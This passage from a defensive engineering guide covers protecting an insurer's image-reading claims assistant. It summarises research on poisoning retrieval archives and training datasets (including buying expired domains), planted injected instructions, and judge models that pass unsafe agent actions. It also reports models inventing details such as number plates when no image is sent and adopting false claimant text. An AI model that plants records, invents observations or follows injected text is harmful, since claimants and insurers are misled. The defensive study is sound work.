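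This attack required no access to the model or the archive, but the attacker had to know the question and its picture in advance. A claimant who plans two claims can nearly meet that condition by choosing the second claim's photograph before submitting the first.

*MM-PoisonRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) used text-only queries and collections from two sets of questions about images. One planted image-caption pair per question, made without access to the system, produced the attacker's answer up to 46% of the time. A single pair aimed at all questions reduced correct answers to between 0% and 23%, depending on the setup, but making it required full access to the retriever, the reranker and the answering model. Pairs aimed at one question were less effective when the model received two items, because a genuine record beside the planted one gave the model a chance to answer correctly.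 The retrievers were CLIP and similar models, so the result for the pair aimed at all questions may not apply to an archive that uses a newer retriever.

### Defences and what they cost

Liu and colleagues tried several defences against planted image-text pairs, both consistent ones, where the picture shows what the text describes, and inconsistent ones, where it doesn't. The table gives the attack success rate before and after each defence, and the defence's effect on correct answers when there is no attack.

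| Defence | Consistent pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Correct answers without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the question | 94% to 74% | 98% to 95% | Not reported |
| Remove exact duplicate images | 94%, unchanged | 98% to 54% | Not reported |
| Search by image only | 95% to 60% | 100% to 85% | 95% to 35% |
| Search by text only | 95% to 75% | 100% to 40% | 95% to 15% |
| Search by each separately and merge the results | 95% to 65% | 100% to 85% | 95% to 60% |
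| Clean every image with a diffusion model | Down 66 points | Down 4 points | 82% to 70% |

The three changes to the search were tested on only 20 questions. The cleaning was tested on a second collection of 335,135 images, where it took about 23 hours on four powerful graphics processors. Removing duplicates takes little compute and is worth doing, but it worked only because the attackers had planted the same picture five times, and changing one byte in each copy would defeat it.

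Comparing each picture with its caption doesn't solve the problem either. When Ha and colleagues set such a filter to flag 5% of sound pairs, it flagged none of the planted ones. A detector that looked for odd wording and altered pixels caught at most 10.4% of the planted pairs. It caught only 3–4% of those meant to affect every question, no better than chance.

Shereen and colleagues found that fetching five pages instead of one gave some protection. Attackers who prepared for five pages regained much of their influence with CLIP, but almost none with ColPali or GME. The team also asked a second model to judge whether each answer was relevant and supported by the fetched page. Two of the three judges recognised nearly all the attacks until the attackers optimised their pages against that judge. The team concludes that a judge does not make the system more robust. This seems too pessimistic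 for an operator who keeps its choice of judge secret, since pages that fooled one judge did not fool the others.

### Training data that changes after collection

Many large image datasets contain only links and captions, because storing and sharing billions of pictures would be expensive and could infringe copyright. Each user downloads the pictures from the original websites, perhaps years after the dataset's maintainers saw them. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how someone could exploit this delay. When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, someone else can buy it and put any picture behind the old links, while the captions in the dataset stay the same.

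An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million image-caption pairs, for $60 a year. Collecting the links for COYO-700M took nearly a year, so on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that anyone could buy for less than $1,000 in total.

To measure the possible harm, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP-type model on it. The model misclassified a chosen picture as the attacker intended in 60% of cases. The researchers also searched two datasets for signs that anyone had used the method and found none.

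Their main remedy is for the dataset's maintainer to publish a cryptographic hash of every image, so that anyone downloading the images can discard files that no longer match. The check reliably detects changes, but it also rejects harmless ones, because websites often resize or recompress their pictures. Of 3.3 million images the researchers had downloaded in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would have discarded the other 62% of the available images, nearly all of them probably harmless. A perceptual hash would tolerate small edits, but an attacker could design a poisoned picture to match it.

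Six datasets added image hashes after the researchers contacted their maintainers, and the most popular download tool can now check them. Some later datasets were released without hashes. A company that buys a model should ask the developer whether it checked the hashes of its training images. The insurer can avoid most of the waste in its own training data by storing the files themselves. A training list that only points to files in the claims system has the same weakness as a list of web links.

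### How many altered samples are enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, so a larger dataset would offer some protection. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About the same number of poisoned documents was enough at every size, although the largest training set was about 43 times as big as the smallest. The same was true of fine-tuning, the kind of training an insurer is most likely to do itself.

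These were text-only models. The CLIP experiment, which replaced 1,000 images, is the closest comparison for image-text training, but it used only one model and one dataset size, so it can't show whether the number stays constant as the dataset grows. Until someone tests this, the insurer should not count on thousands of honest claims to dilute a few planted ones.

### Binding an image to its caption

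When a claim enters the archive, the insurer should record who supplied each file and when, and compute a hard hash of the image and another of the caption. These two hashes can't show that the image and the caption belong together, so the insurer needs a third:

h₁ = H(image), h₂ = H(caption), h₃ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂).

H is the hash function, and ‖ means that the software joins the two codes end to end.

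Suppose claim A has a photograph of hail damage captioned "hail, paid in full", and claim B has a photograph of a parking dent captioned "parking damage, refused". An intruder swaps the two captions and moves each caption's hash along with it. The table shows the result, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| Record after the swap | Image hash | Caption hash | Pair hash recomputed | Pair hash stored |
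|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim A | 7c1e, matches | c836, matches | 9d12 | e04a |
| Claim B | 19fd, matches | 52b9, matches | 6fa5 | 3b77 |

Both images and both captions are unchanged, so the first two hashes still match. Only the pair hash detects the altered pairing, which makes it look as if the insurer paid for a parking dent as hail damage.

The intruder could also replace the stored pair hashes, so the insurer should sign each one with a key kept off the archive's server. The signed data should include the claim number and the source, or someone could move a complete record to another claim. Leaving the image out of a hash creates a similar gap. According to Carlini and colleagues, LAION-5B's first hashes covered the link and the caption but not the image, so a new picture behind an old link would have passed the check.

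The search vectors need protection too, because changing a vector can raise a record's search ranking without altering its image or caption. The insurer can include a hash of each vector in the signed data or regularly rebuild the vectors from signed records.

### Deciding what enters the archive

A signature confirms that the insurer approved a record, but the insurer can approve a false record. It should therefore limit who can add to the archive. Uploads should go to a separate store until an employee approves them. The assistant should not be able to write to the archive, because an injected instruction could make it plant a record. Refused claims can stay in the fraud team's files, where a fingerprint search can still find them, but the assistant should not use them as precedents.

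Waiting before adding new content to a dataset also helps. Wikipedia's editors reverse most vandalism, but a training snapshot may capture it first. Carlini and colleagues estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism reversed in time from 50% to 90%. An insurer could wait until a claim has been closed for several months before adding its images and captions, to allow time to discover fraud.

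Before admitting a new record, software can check whether it ranks suspiciously high for many unrelated queries. For example, if the archive has 50,000 records and the software runs 1,000 old queries, retrieving three records for each (k = 3), the results have 3,000 places and an average record appears 0.06 times. A new record that appears 50 times is worth reviewing, although a record with an unusually typical claim might also appear that often. None of the three retrieval studies tested this check, and it would miss a record aimed at a single query.

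For those records, the insurer can require agreement among independent sources. The assistant answers from each fetched record separately, and software accepts a conclusion only if most answers support it. Shereen and colleagues expect this to expose a single planted page easily, but warn that it can slow the system and reduce accuracy. The check fails if the attacker plants enough records to form a majority, as five planted pairs would when k is 3. The software should therefore count all records from the same claimant or garage as one source. If there are too few independent records, the report should cite no precedent.

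### Removing a record and tracing its effects

The insurer may discover a planted record only after the assistant has used it many times. For every report, the software should log the claim numbers and pair hashes of the fetched records, their ranking, and the versions of the archive and the model. To remove a record, the insurer has to delete the files the assistant can reach, along with the record's vector, thumbnail and any cached copies. It should keep one copy outside the archive as evidence and block the pair hash so a restored backup can't bring the record back.

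The insurer can then use the log to find the affected reports. If there are 140, it can run each of those claims again without the record and send an adjuster every case in which the recommended payment changes. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the software should also repeat each run with the record included, to measure how much the recommendation varies when the input stays the same. Some of the affected claims may themselves have been added to the archive as precedents, and the insurer has to trace those in the same way.

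Deleting a record does not remove its influence from a model that has already trained on it. The insurer should keep a list of the pair hashes used in each training run. If the planted record's hash is on the list, the insurer can restore a version of the model from before that run or retrain without the record.

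## Checking that the answer follows the image

The assistant's report can be wrong even when the photograph is genuine, the archive is clean and nobody has planted an instruction. Such an error is a failure of faithfulness, the degree to which the input supports an output that claims to describe it.

Suppose the photograph shows a hatchback with a dented rear left door and an intact rear window. The assistant might mention a broken wing mirror, although no mirror is in view. It might report a cracked rear window because the claimant's description mentions one. Or it might report the dented door without using the photograph, because most claims of this kind involve a dented door. An adjuster who compares that last answer with the photograph will find nothing wrong, but the assistant would have written the same about an undamaged car.

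Each failure needs its own test. Comparing the objects in the report with those in the photograph shows whether the model invented any, as it did with the mirror. Running the same photograph with a true and a false description shows whether it took details from the text, as it did with the window. Removing the photograph or swapping it for another shows whether it guessed without relying on the image, as it did with the dent.

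### Objects that are not in the picture

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), a measure from 2018, compares the objects in a caption with a list of the objects in the image:

CHAIR = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned.

If the assistant mentions a car, a door, a wall, a window and a mirror, and only the mirror is absent from the image, the score is 1/5, or 0.2. A second version of the score is the share of captions that mention at least one absent object.

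A model can improve its CHAIR score by saying less. A report that mentions only the car scores a perfect 0, even though it omits the dent. For this reason, *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) recommends reporting an F1 score alongside CHAIR. CHAIR also checks only objects, so it doesn't penalize a report that puts the dent on the wrong door.

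POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), from 2023, tests models with yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a mirror in the image. Some questions are about objects that are not in the image. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) explains that POPE includes absent objects chosen at random, objects that are common in the whole image collection, and objects that usually appear together with those in the picture. The last group tests whether a model assumes there is a mirror because it sees a car door. A model that always answers yes would find every object that is present, so evaluators also report the share of yes answers. POPE's answer key has had errors, and *Mask What Matters* (2026) uses RePOPE, a later version that corrects the labels and removes the ambiguous cases.

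Both measures are old, but researchers still rely on them. *Beyond Global Editing* (August 2026) applies them to LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, both from 2023. Other 2026 evaluations add newer tests. *Adversarial Orthogonal Disentanglement for LVLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026) also uses AMBER, HallusionBench and OCRBench. AMBER covers both free descriptions and fixed questions, HallusionBench tests reasoning under specially designed visual conditions, and OCRBench tests reading. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) adds MMHal-Bench, a set of only 96 questions whose answers GPT-4o marks. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), no single measure of faithfulness has become standard.

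None of these tests contains a garage invoice or a list of car parts. The insurer can build a more relevant test by having employees list the visible parts and damage in a few hundred old photographs. The test should count both missed and invented damage, since either can change the payment.

### Answers that do not use the picture

*MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) asked models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images without sending any images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added instructions common in model evaluations, most models did so 90–100% of the time. The invented details included car number plates. If a claimant's photograph failed to upload, an assistant could therefore invent a number plate, and nothing in its report would reveal the error.

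The invented answers also skew toward noteworthy findings. When the team asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose non-existent medical images, it named diseases more often than it found nothing wrong. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) suggests this happens because training data never include missing or mismatched images, and people usually ask about a picture because it shows something noteworthy. When the picture is missing, the model answers as if it had seen a likely one, which tends to contain a noteworthy finding. In an insurance claim, that finding would probably be damage.

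A high benchmark score doesn't show that a model's answers follow the image. Asadi's team divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. Across six benchmarks, the ratio averaged 70–80% for four leading models. Part of this is luck, since on a test with four options per question, a model that scores 75% with images would reach a ratio of 33% by guessing at random without them. But luck can't explain how well a small text-only model did after the team trained it on questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

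The benefit of seeing the image also varies by subject. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, it ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points across ten domains, so the insurer has to measure the benefit on its own claims.

Software can catch a failed upload by refusing to call the model unless the canonical copy is attached. To test whether the assistant uses the pictures it receives, the insurer can swap them. Suppose it takes 100 closed claims, replaces each photograph with one from another claim, and asks the assistant which part of the car is damaged. If the two photographs show damage to the same part in 25 cases, an assistant that answers from the photograph should repeat its original answer about 25 times. If it repeats the answer 60 times, many of its answers don't depend on the photograph. The prompt shouldn't mention the swap, because models behave differently when told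 that the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they told a model that it had no image and should guess.

The comparison is less conclusive for a single claim. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares each answer with the one the model gives without the image, but treats a match only as an indirect sign that the model didn't use the image, since the output alone can't show whether it did. For example, a model might guess that a door is dented without the photograph, then give the same answer with the photograph because it sees the dent.

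### Statements taken from the text

The second failure, the borrowed window, requires a modality conflict. The insurer can measure it with a text-following rate. It first asks questions with the image alone and keeps those that the model answers correctly. It then adds a false description and counts how many answers turn wrong:

text-following rate = answers that turn wrong / answers that were right from the image alone.

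If 60 of 200 correct answers turn wrong, the rate is 30%, though with a sample of this size the true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 37%. The insurer should also run the same questions with a true description and with an irrelevant one. If many answers turn wrong in those tests too, the model's answers are unstable or sensitive to added text in general, so the false statement isn't the only cause.

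Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran an early test of this kind in *Words or Vision*. They gave ten models 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and web pages. They added text that supported the right answer, supported a wrong one or was irrelevant. A sentence before the added text warned the model that the text might contain errors.

The table shows the results for documents, the category closest to an invoice. The last column is the lowest text-following rate consistent with the two accuracies. The true rate could be higher, because some wrong answers may have become correct.

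| Model | Accuracy from the image alone | Accuracy with false text | Text-following rate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 87.0% | 84.6% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 73.6% | 13% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.5% | 57.5% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.4% | 38.2% | 45% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 53.6% | 10.0% | 81% |

Qwen2-VL-7B was the most accurate model on documents when given only the image, so accuracy on clean inputs is a poor guide to resistance to false text. Larger language models were slightly less biased towards text, and placing the text before the image made the bias worse. Fine-tuning with added true, false and irrelevant text reduced the bias. These models are now old, but newer models still have this weakness.

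*MIBench* (Miao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 913 images with five texts, ranging from correct to misleading guidance, and asked the same question each time. A model counted as consistent on an image if it gave the same answer with all five texts. On a smaller, harder selection, closed models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were consistent on only about 50% of the questions that depended on the image. When the answer was in the text and the images varied instead, they were consistent on about 80%. The test needs no answer key, so the insurer could run it on thousands of old claims. However, a consistent model may still be wrong, and an inconsistent one may have changed its answer because correct guidance improved it for good reasons.

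### A closer look at conflicting text

A September 2026 study examines whether it matters when the model reads the text. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, built 998 cases, half with ordinary photographs and half with AI-generated pictures of strange scenes. The strange scenes conflict with what people expect in several ways:

- an unexpected object, such as ice cream in a microwave
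- an unexpected property, such as a green light at the top of a traffic signal
- an unexpected action, such as animals fighting at a watering hole instead of drinking
- an unexpected use, such as a fork for soup
- an unexpected setting, such as the northern lights over the Eiffel Tower.

For each picture, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question, the answer visible in the picture, and one true, one false and one irrelevant sentence. For the strange scenes, the false sentence describes what people would expect, such as sugar going into coffee when the picture shows salt. GPT-4o mini marked the responses, giving half marks to refusals and uncertainty.

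Lai and Huang tested six models under several conditions. In the basic condition, the model received the picture, the sentence and an instruction to trust the picture if the two disagreed. Another prompt gave this instruction more forcefully. In the two-step method, the model first described the picture without seeing the sentence. A second call then received the description, the sentence and the question, but not the picture, and gave the final answer. The table shows accuracy on the strange scenes.

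| Model | Picture alone | With false text, basic prompt | With false text, stronger prompt | With false text, two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 50.5% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 66.7% | 80.8% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% | 62.3% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 71.3% | 79.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% | 68.3% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% | 76.0% | 68.0% |

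With the basic prompt, GPT-5.1 adopted the false sentence in 92.0% of cases, Qwen3-VL Thinking in 54.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 54.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 29.3%, Kimi K2.5 in 23.0% and Qwen3-VL Instruct in 14.2%. The two-step method lowered GPT-5.1's rate to 8.4% but raised Kimi K2.5's to 29.1%.

These shares include questions that the model got wrong without any text, so they are not text-following rates as defined above. GPT-5.1 answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly from the picture alone. Many of its wrong answers probably matched the false sentence even before the model saw it, because that sentence describes the usual case.

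The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. One asks what utensil people typically use to eat soup from a bowl, and the study counts "fork" as correct because the picture shows a fork. A model that answers "spoon" has answered the question as written. This may be why accuracy was low without any text, and why five of the six models did better with a false sentence than with none. The basic prompt included an instruction to prioritise the picture, which the picture-only prompt lacked.

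The ordinary photographs avoid this ambiguity because the usual answer is also the visible one. On these, false text lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 64.0% to 39.1%. Ignoring half marks, this implies a text-following rate of at least 39%, which is a better guide for an insurer than the 92.0%. Accuracy was 64.1% when the false text was a hedged sentence and 62.5% when it was a short, less specific one, so the large drop came from the confident, detailed sentence.

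True text lowered accuracy on the strange scenes by 8.4 to 13.6 points for GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL Thinking, but raised it by 20.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nobody has separately checked that all the sentences treated as true are accurate.

The source of the false text also affects accuracy. When GPT-4o rewrote the sentences for 100 of the strange scenes, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% with the basic prompt, compared with 7.9% in the main test. The exact figures are therefore not a sound basis for choosing a model.

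### Whether telling the model to trust the image helps

GPT-5.1 scored 7.9% with the basic prompt, even though that prompt included an instruction to prefer the picture. Three stronger wordings raised the score to between 48.5% and 57.3%. Asking the model to list the visual evidence and the text's statements separately before answering raised it to 73.5%. The stronger prompt in the table improved the scores of five of the six models and slightly lowered the score of the other.

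Deng and colleagues found a much smaller effect. When they told Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text, its preference for the text fell from 16.8% to 14.2%. Lai and Huang's larger gains may come partly from clearer questions, because two of their three stronger prompts also told the model to answer for the specific image. An insurer's questions should already make this clear, so the insurer should expect less improvement.

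Step-by-step reasoning was unreliable. It raised GPT-5.1's accuracy to 48.1% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 20.5 points and Qwen3-VL Instruct's by 22.3.

The same caution applies to the two-step method, whose second prompt also asks about the specific image rather than what is typical. A fairer comparison lets the first call read the false sentence and keeps the second call the same. Compared with that version, withholding the sentence raised accuracy by 20.5 points for GPT-5.1 and by 3.5 to 8.2 points for four other models, but lowered accuracy by 5.2 points for Kimi K2.5. Even this comparison slightly favours withholding, because the version with the sentence encouraged the model to use it. With GPT-4o's sentences, three of the four models tested did better with the basic prompt than with the two-step method.

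Describing the image first is still a sensible default for the insurer. The claimant has a stake in what the assistant sees, and a finding made before the assistant reads the claimant's description is at least independent of it. The method took about 1.5 times as long in Lai and Huang's tests, which hardly matters for a claim. The insurer should compare it with the single-step method on its own model and claims, since some models evidently use text to interpret images.

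### Questions the image cannot answer

The claim-by-claim procedure for checking descriptions depends on the model recognising when a photograph can't settle a question. *MMOOC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability, called abstention, in 18 models with more than 41,000 image-question pairs. Five types of question can't be answered from the image because the picture or wording is ambiguous, the question assumes something false, the relevant area is hidden or out of frame, the evidence for a logical conclusion is incomplete, or the answer requires background such as a date or place. Three other types contain a distraction but can still be answered: the question includes a false premise that doesn't affect the answer, has only one answerable part, or describes a different scene while asking about something visible.

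The answerable questions keep a model that refuses everything from getting full marks. The table shows selected results for open-ended questions. Each of the first three scores averages the model's refusal rate and the quality of its explanations for refusing. The last score averages its accuracy and the quality of its explanations.

| Model | False assumption | Hidden or out of frame | Missing background | Only partly answerable |
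|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.0 | 40.5 | 70.5 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 85.3 | 26.5 | 41.5 | 72.3 |
| GPT-4o | 58.3 | 21.0 | 57.8 | 62.5 |
| o1 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 53.8 | 56.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0 | 15.5 | 46.5 | 32.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5 | 16.5 | 20.3 | 22.8 |

All six models did poorly when the relevant area was hidden or out of frame. A claimant's photograph often cuts off part of the car, so the assistant may well describe a window that is not visible in it.

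The very low scores for the last two models need checking before anyone relies on them. A model that answers too readily should do well on the answerable questions, but these two did badly on those as well as the unanswerable ones. Their output may have been cut short or marked wrongly. GPT-4o and o1 had an advantage, because Zhu's team wrote questions with both models and kept only those on which GPT-4o, o1 and o3 agreed about whether an answer was possible.

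When Qwen3-VL-8B was instructed to refuse if unsure, it refused more of the unanswerable questions but did worse on the answerable ones. A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning balanced the two better. Fine-tuning InternVL3-2B on suitable examples raised the quality of its refusals from 27.5 to 41.0 but lowered its score on a general test of visual ability from 60.8 to 56.4.

The insurer should keep "not decidable" as a permitted answer but measure wrong refusals separately, since each one costs an adjuster time.

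### Cited regions and second models

In the claim-by-claim procedure, the assistant marks the part of the photograph that supports each finding, so an adjuster can check a reported dent in seconds. For an invoice, software can run OCR on the marked area and compare the result with the total in the report.

A model can mark an area of an image without having used it to reach its answer. Asadi's team found that descriptions of absent images looked just like descriptions of real ones, and a model could invent a location as easily as a number plate. The insurer could test for this by covering the marked area and asking the question again. If the assistant still reports a dent in the rear door when a grey rectangle hides the door, the finding didn't come from that area. None of the studies here measured how well this test works, and covering an area can itself confuse a model, so the insurer should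 first try it on photographs with known damage.

A second model can also check the first, but this gave little protection in the medical injection study. Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Hallucination as Exploit*. They asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether an agent's proposed actions were safe, and it allowed 99.25% of the unsafe ones. The best of four improved versions, which deliberated over several turns, still allowed 79.27% and completed only 71% of the legitimate tasks.

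These were judgements about actions under attack, so they don't show how often a second model would miss an invented mirror. But they suggest that more discussion of the same material adds little, so the second model should receive different information. The insurer could give it the full-size region and an open question, such as "What condition is the window in?", and withhold the claimant's description and the first model's answer. Software can then compare the two answers and send disagreements to the adjuster.

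### Tying actions to verified observations

A false observation becomes more serious when it triggers an action. Suppose the insurer later lets the assistant pay small garage invoices itself. If the assistant misreads £180 as £780, it may send the wrong amount even though nobody attacked it. A prompt injection filter wouldn't catch the error, because there is no injected instruction.

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed evidence-carrying agents to address this problem. The model may propose an action, but its own statements don't count as evidence for it. The insurer's payment would go through these steps:

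1. The assistant proposes to pay £780 to a particular garage.
2. A fixed list gives the conditions for a payment. For example, the amount must match the total on the invoice, the account must match the garage's record, and the claim must be open.
3. Separate programs check each condition. One runs OCR on the invoice, and others query the insurer's records.
4. Each program issues a certificate that states what it found, where, with what confidence and from how trustworthy a source.
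5. A simple program compares the certificates with the list. It allows the payment, asks a person or blocks it, and logs the reason.

Here the OCR program reads £180, so the payment doesn't go through.

The method can still fail if the list lacks a necessary condition, if a bug lets an action bypass the gate, or if a checking program accepts something false. The researchers show that the probability of a wrongly allowed action is at most

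δ₁ + δ₂ + Σε,

where δ₁ is the probability of a missing condition, δ₂ that of a bypass, and Σε the sum of the checking programs' error rates for the false conditions. With one false condition and invented values of 1%, 0.5% and 2%, the limit is 3.5%. The formula doesn't make the system safe, but it tells the insurer which rates to measure.

Requiring two programs to agree can lower the error rate if their errors are independent. This advantage disappears if an attacker controls both programs' inputs, such as a web page's code and its appearance on screen.

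In a test with 200 constructed tasks, the complete system blocked all 140 unsafe actions and completed all 60 legitimate ones, though the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.7%. When the gate consulted only one source, 40% of the attacks based on false observations got through. In a separate browser test with 120 tasks, the system allowed no unsafe actions but completed only 85.7% of the legitimate tasks.

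Zhang's team also reports that none of 1,700 direct attacks on the checking programs got past the gate. The team had already fixed weaknesses that earlier attacks exposed, so this result is weaker evidence about new attacks. In another stress test, 428 of 600 attacks that manipulated metadata or document structure succeeded against the parser. The team has not tested the method in a full live deployment.

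The approach suits amounts, account numbers and web addresses, which ordinary software can check. It is less suited to damage, because only a person or another vision model can certify a dent, and a vision model's certificate is only as reliable as the model is at judging photographs of cars. The insurer could therefore automate the payment checks but require a person to confirm the damage on claims above a certain sum.

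### When the text should prevail

All these tests treat the image as the correct source, but sometimes it isn't. Lai and Huang warn that when an image is ambiguous, low-quality or deceptive, a system may need to report the conflict, ask for clarification or abstain.

The insurer should consider how clear the image is and who wrote the text. A policy record written before the accident deserves more trust than the claimant's description, because nobody created it to support this claim.

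| Conflict | Source to follow | Entry in the report |
|---|---|---|
| A sharp photograph shows an intact window, and the claimant says it is cracked | Photograph | Contradiction, close-up requested |
| The car looks black under a street lamp, and the policy says blue | Policy record | Blue according to the policy, colour unclear in the photograph |
| Mud hides two characters of the number plate, and the others match the policy | Policy record | Partial match, with the visible characters listed |
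| A blurred photograph shows a dark patch, and the claimant calls it a dent | Neither | Not decidable, new photograph requested |
| A sharp photograph shows a different make of car from the policy | Neither | Conflict, sent to an adjuster |

The model's stated confidence is a poor way to decide whether the image is clear enough. In Lai and Huang's two-step method, the second call could rely on the text if the first call's confidence was below 0.4. In a later analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, they simulated replacing the two-step answer with the basic one whenever confidence fell below a threshold. Accuracy barely changed at any threshold up to 0.85, because the confidence scores clustered together. The insurer can instead use measurable properties, such as sharpness, brightness and the number of pixels covering the relevant part of the car.

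When a record overrides the image, the report should name the record as the source. The entry "blue car visible in photograph" would be false even if the car is blue, and a later reader might count it as independent confirmation of the policy.

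## Marking outputs so that others can verify them

A report that passes the insurer's checks can still change after delivery, or circulate with nothing to show who produced it. A mark lets an adjuster, a garage or a court confirm where an output came from, and a signed mark also shows whether the file has changed since it was signed.

A mark of origin does not show whether an output is faithful to its source. If the assistant misreads £180 as £780 and the insurer signs the report, the signature is valid even though the total is wrong. A generated illustration can also be correctly marked "made by AI" and still show the real dent accurately. The insurer can add the results of its checks to the signed record, such as a software comparison of the total with the invoice. Origin and check results should have separate entries, because a single "verified" badge would make them easy to confuse.

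### Marking an edited image

Suppose the insurer wants quotes from several repairers. The claimant's photograph shows a bystander, so an image model paints that person out before the picture leaves the company. The insurer can mark the result in six steps:

1. Record the hard hash of the original, the model and its version, the time, the operation and the area that changed. If the original has a manifest, list it as an ingredient.
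2. Draft the new manifest and reserve a random identifier for it.
3. Embed a watermark that contains the identifier, and save the picture in its final size and format.
4. Compute the hard hash of the finished picture, add it to the manifest, then sign and time-stamp the manifest.
5. Store a copy of the manifest under the identifier, in a database that the repairers can query.
6. Test whether the manifest and the watermark survive the ways in which people will share the picture.

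The watermark must be added before the image is signed because embedding it changes the pixels, so an image watermarked after signing would no longer match its hard hash. For the same reason, the identifier in the watermark can't be a hash of the finished file.

The database needs a long-term owner. If the insurer closes it or changes supplier, nobody will be able to match the watermarks in old pictures to their records. Young and colleagues call for more research on how to run such databases, including whether companies should combine them in one central collection.

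The image model's supplier may already have watermarked the picture, and the insurer should keep that watermark. A second watermark could interfere with the first, so the insurer should test both. Scanned invoices are harder to watermark because, according to Young's team, no robust technique yet exists for purely black-and-white images. The insurer has to rely on the signature for these invoices.

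### What the edit record should contain

The main European guidance on marking is the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Companies that sign it must record in the metadata whether content is AI-generated or manipulated. A repairer who saw only that statement on a photo of a dent might suspect the dent was invented. The Code encourages but does not require signatories to add the names of the system and its provider, the time, and the type of operation (such as object removal).

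| Entry | Weak record | Useful record |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of picture | AI-generated or manipulated | Camera photograph with one generated area |
| Operation | AI edit | Bystander removed, background filled in |
| Area | Not recorded | 400 by 900 pixels at the left edge, away from the car |
| Original | Not recorded | Hard hash and earlier manifest |
| Tool | Not recorded | Name, version and time |

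The edited area covers about 3% of a 12-megapixel photograph, but an edit's size is a poor guide to its importance. An edit of the same size could add the whole dent, while replacing the sky might change 40% of the picture without affecting the claim. The record should therefore include the edit's location as well as its size.

Young and colleagues recommend including a thumbnail of the original, but here it would reveal the bystander, so the insurer should mask that area or leave the thumbnail out. The insurer should also check whether the original's manifest contains a thumbnail.

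The European Commission's Code recommends combining several operations in one metadata marker to limit complexity. This is harmless if the marker lists each operation, but software that reduces the list to "edited with AI" would discard the details a repairer needs. A watermark that holds only a yes-or-no AI flag has the same drawback. An identifier in the watermark lets a repairer find the full record even if their copy has lost its manifest.

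### Reports and other text

The insurer can sign its report as a PDF or an Office document, since both formats can hold a manifest. A paragraph copied into an email loses that protection. The insurer can therefore print a reference number on each report and let authorised recipients look up the signed original.

Plain text has no metadata, so any mark has to be in the choice of words. In one simple scheme, the model uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves before each token, and slightly favours one half. A detector with the key counts the favoured tokens, which should make up about 50% of unmarked text. The table assumes that they make up 60% of marked text, and shows how often unmarked text would reach 60% by chance.

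| Text | Favoured tokens | Chance that unmarked text has as many |
|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 15 | 21% |
| 200 tokens | 120 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 tokens | 600 | Less than one in a billion |
| 200 tokens, half of them replaced in a paraphrase | 110 | 9% |

A detector can't reliably recognise a watermark in a two-line summary, and a modest rewrite makes detection uncertain even in a longer passage. Young and colleagues conclude that every text watermarking method is vulnerable to paraphrasing and performs worse on short text. One study they cite examined Google's SynthID text watermark.

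The European Commission's Code requires signatories to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, and exempts very short text. Signatories may restrict the detector for free-form text to verified experts, including regulators, journalists and researchers, because its results may mislead people. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic has set out how it will mark text from its Claude models, and that experts have rejected claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse.

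In an insurance report, a text watermark is at best a clue about which model wrote a passage. It doesn't protect the figures, since changing £180 to £780 would hardly affect whether the watermark is detected.

### Testing after typical sharing

The Code lists changes that marks should withstand as far as is technically feasible. They make a good test plan for the repairers' picture.

| Kind of change | Examples in the Code | Case to test |
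|---|---|---|
| Altered pixel values | Recompression, added noise, screenshots | A messaging app resaves the picture |
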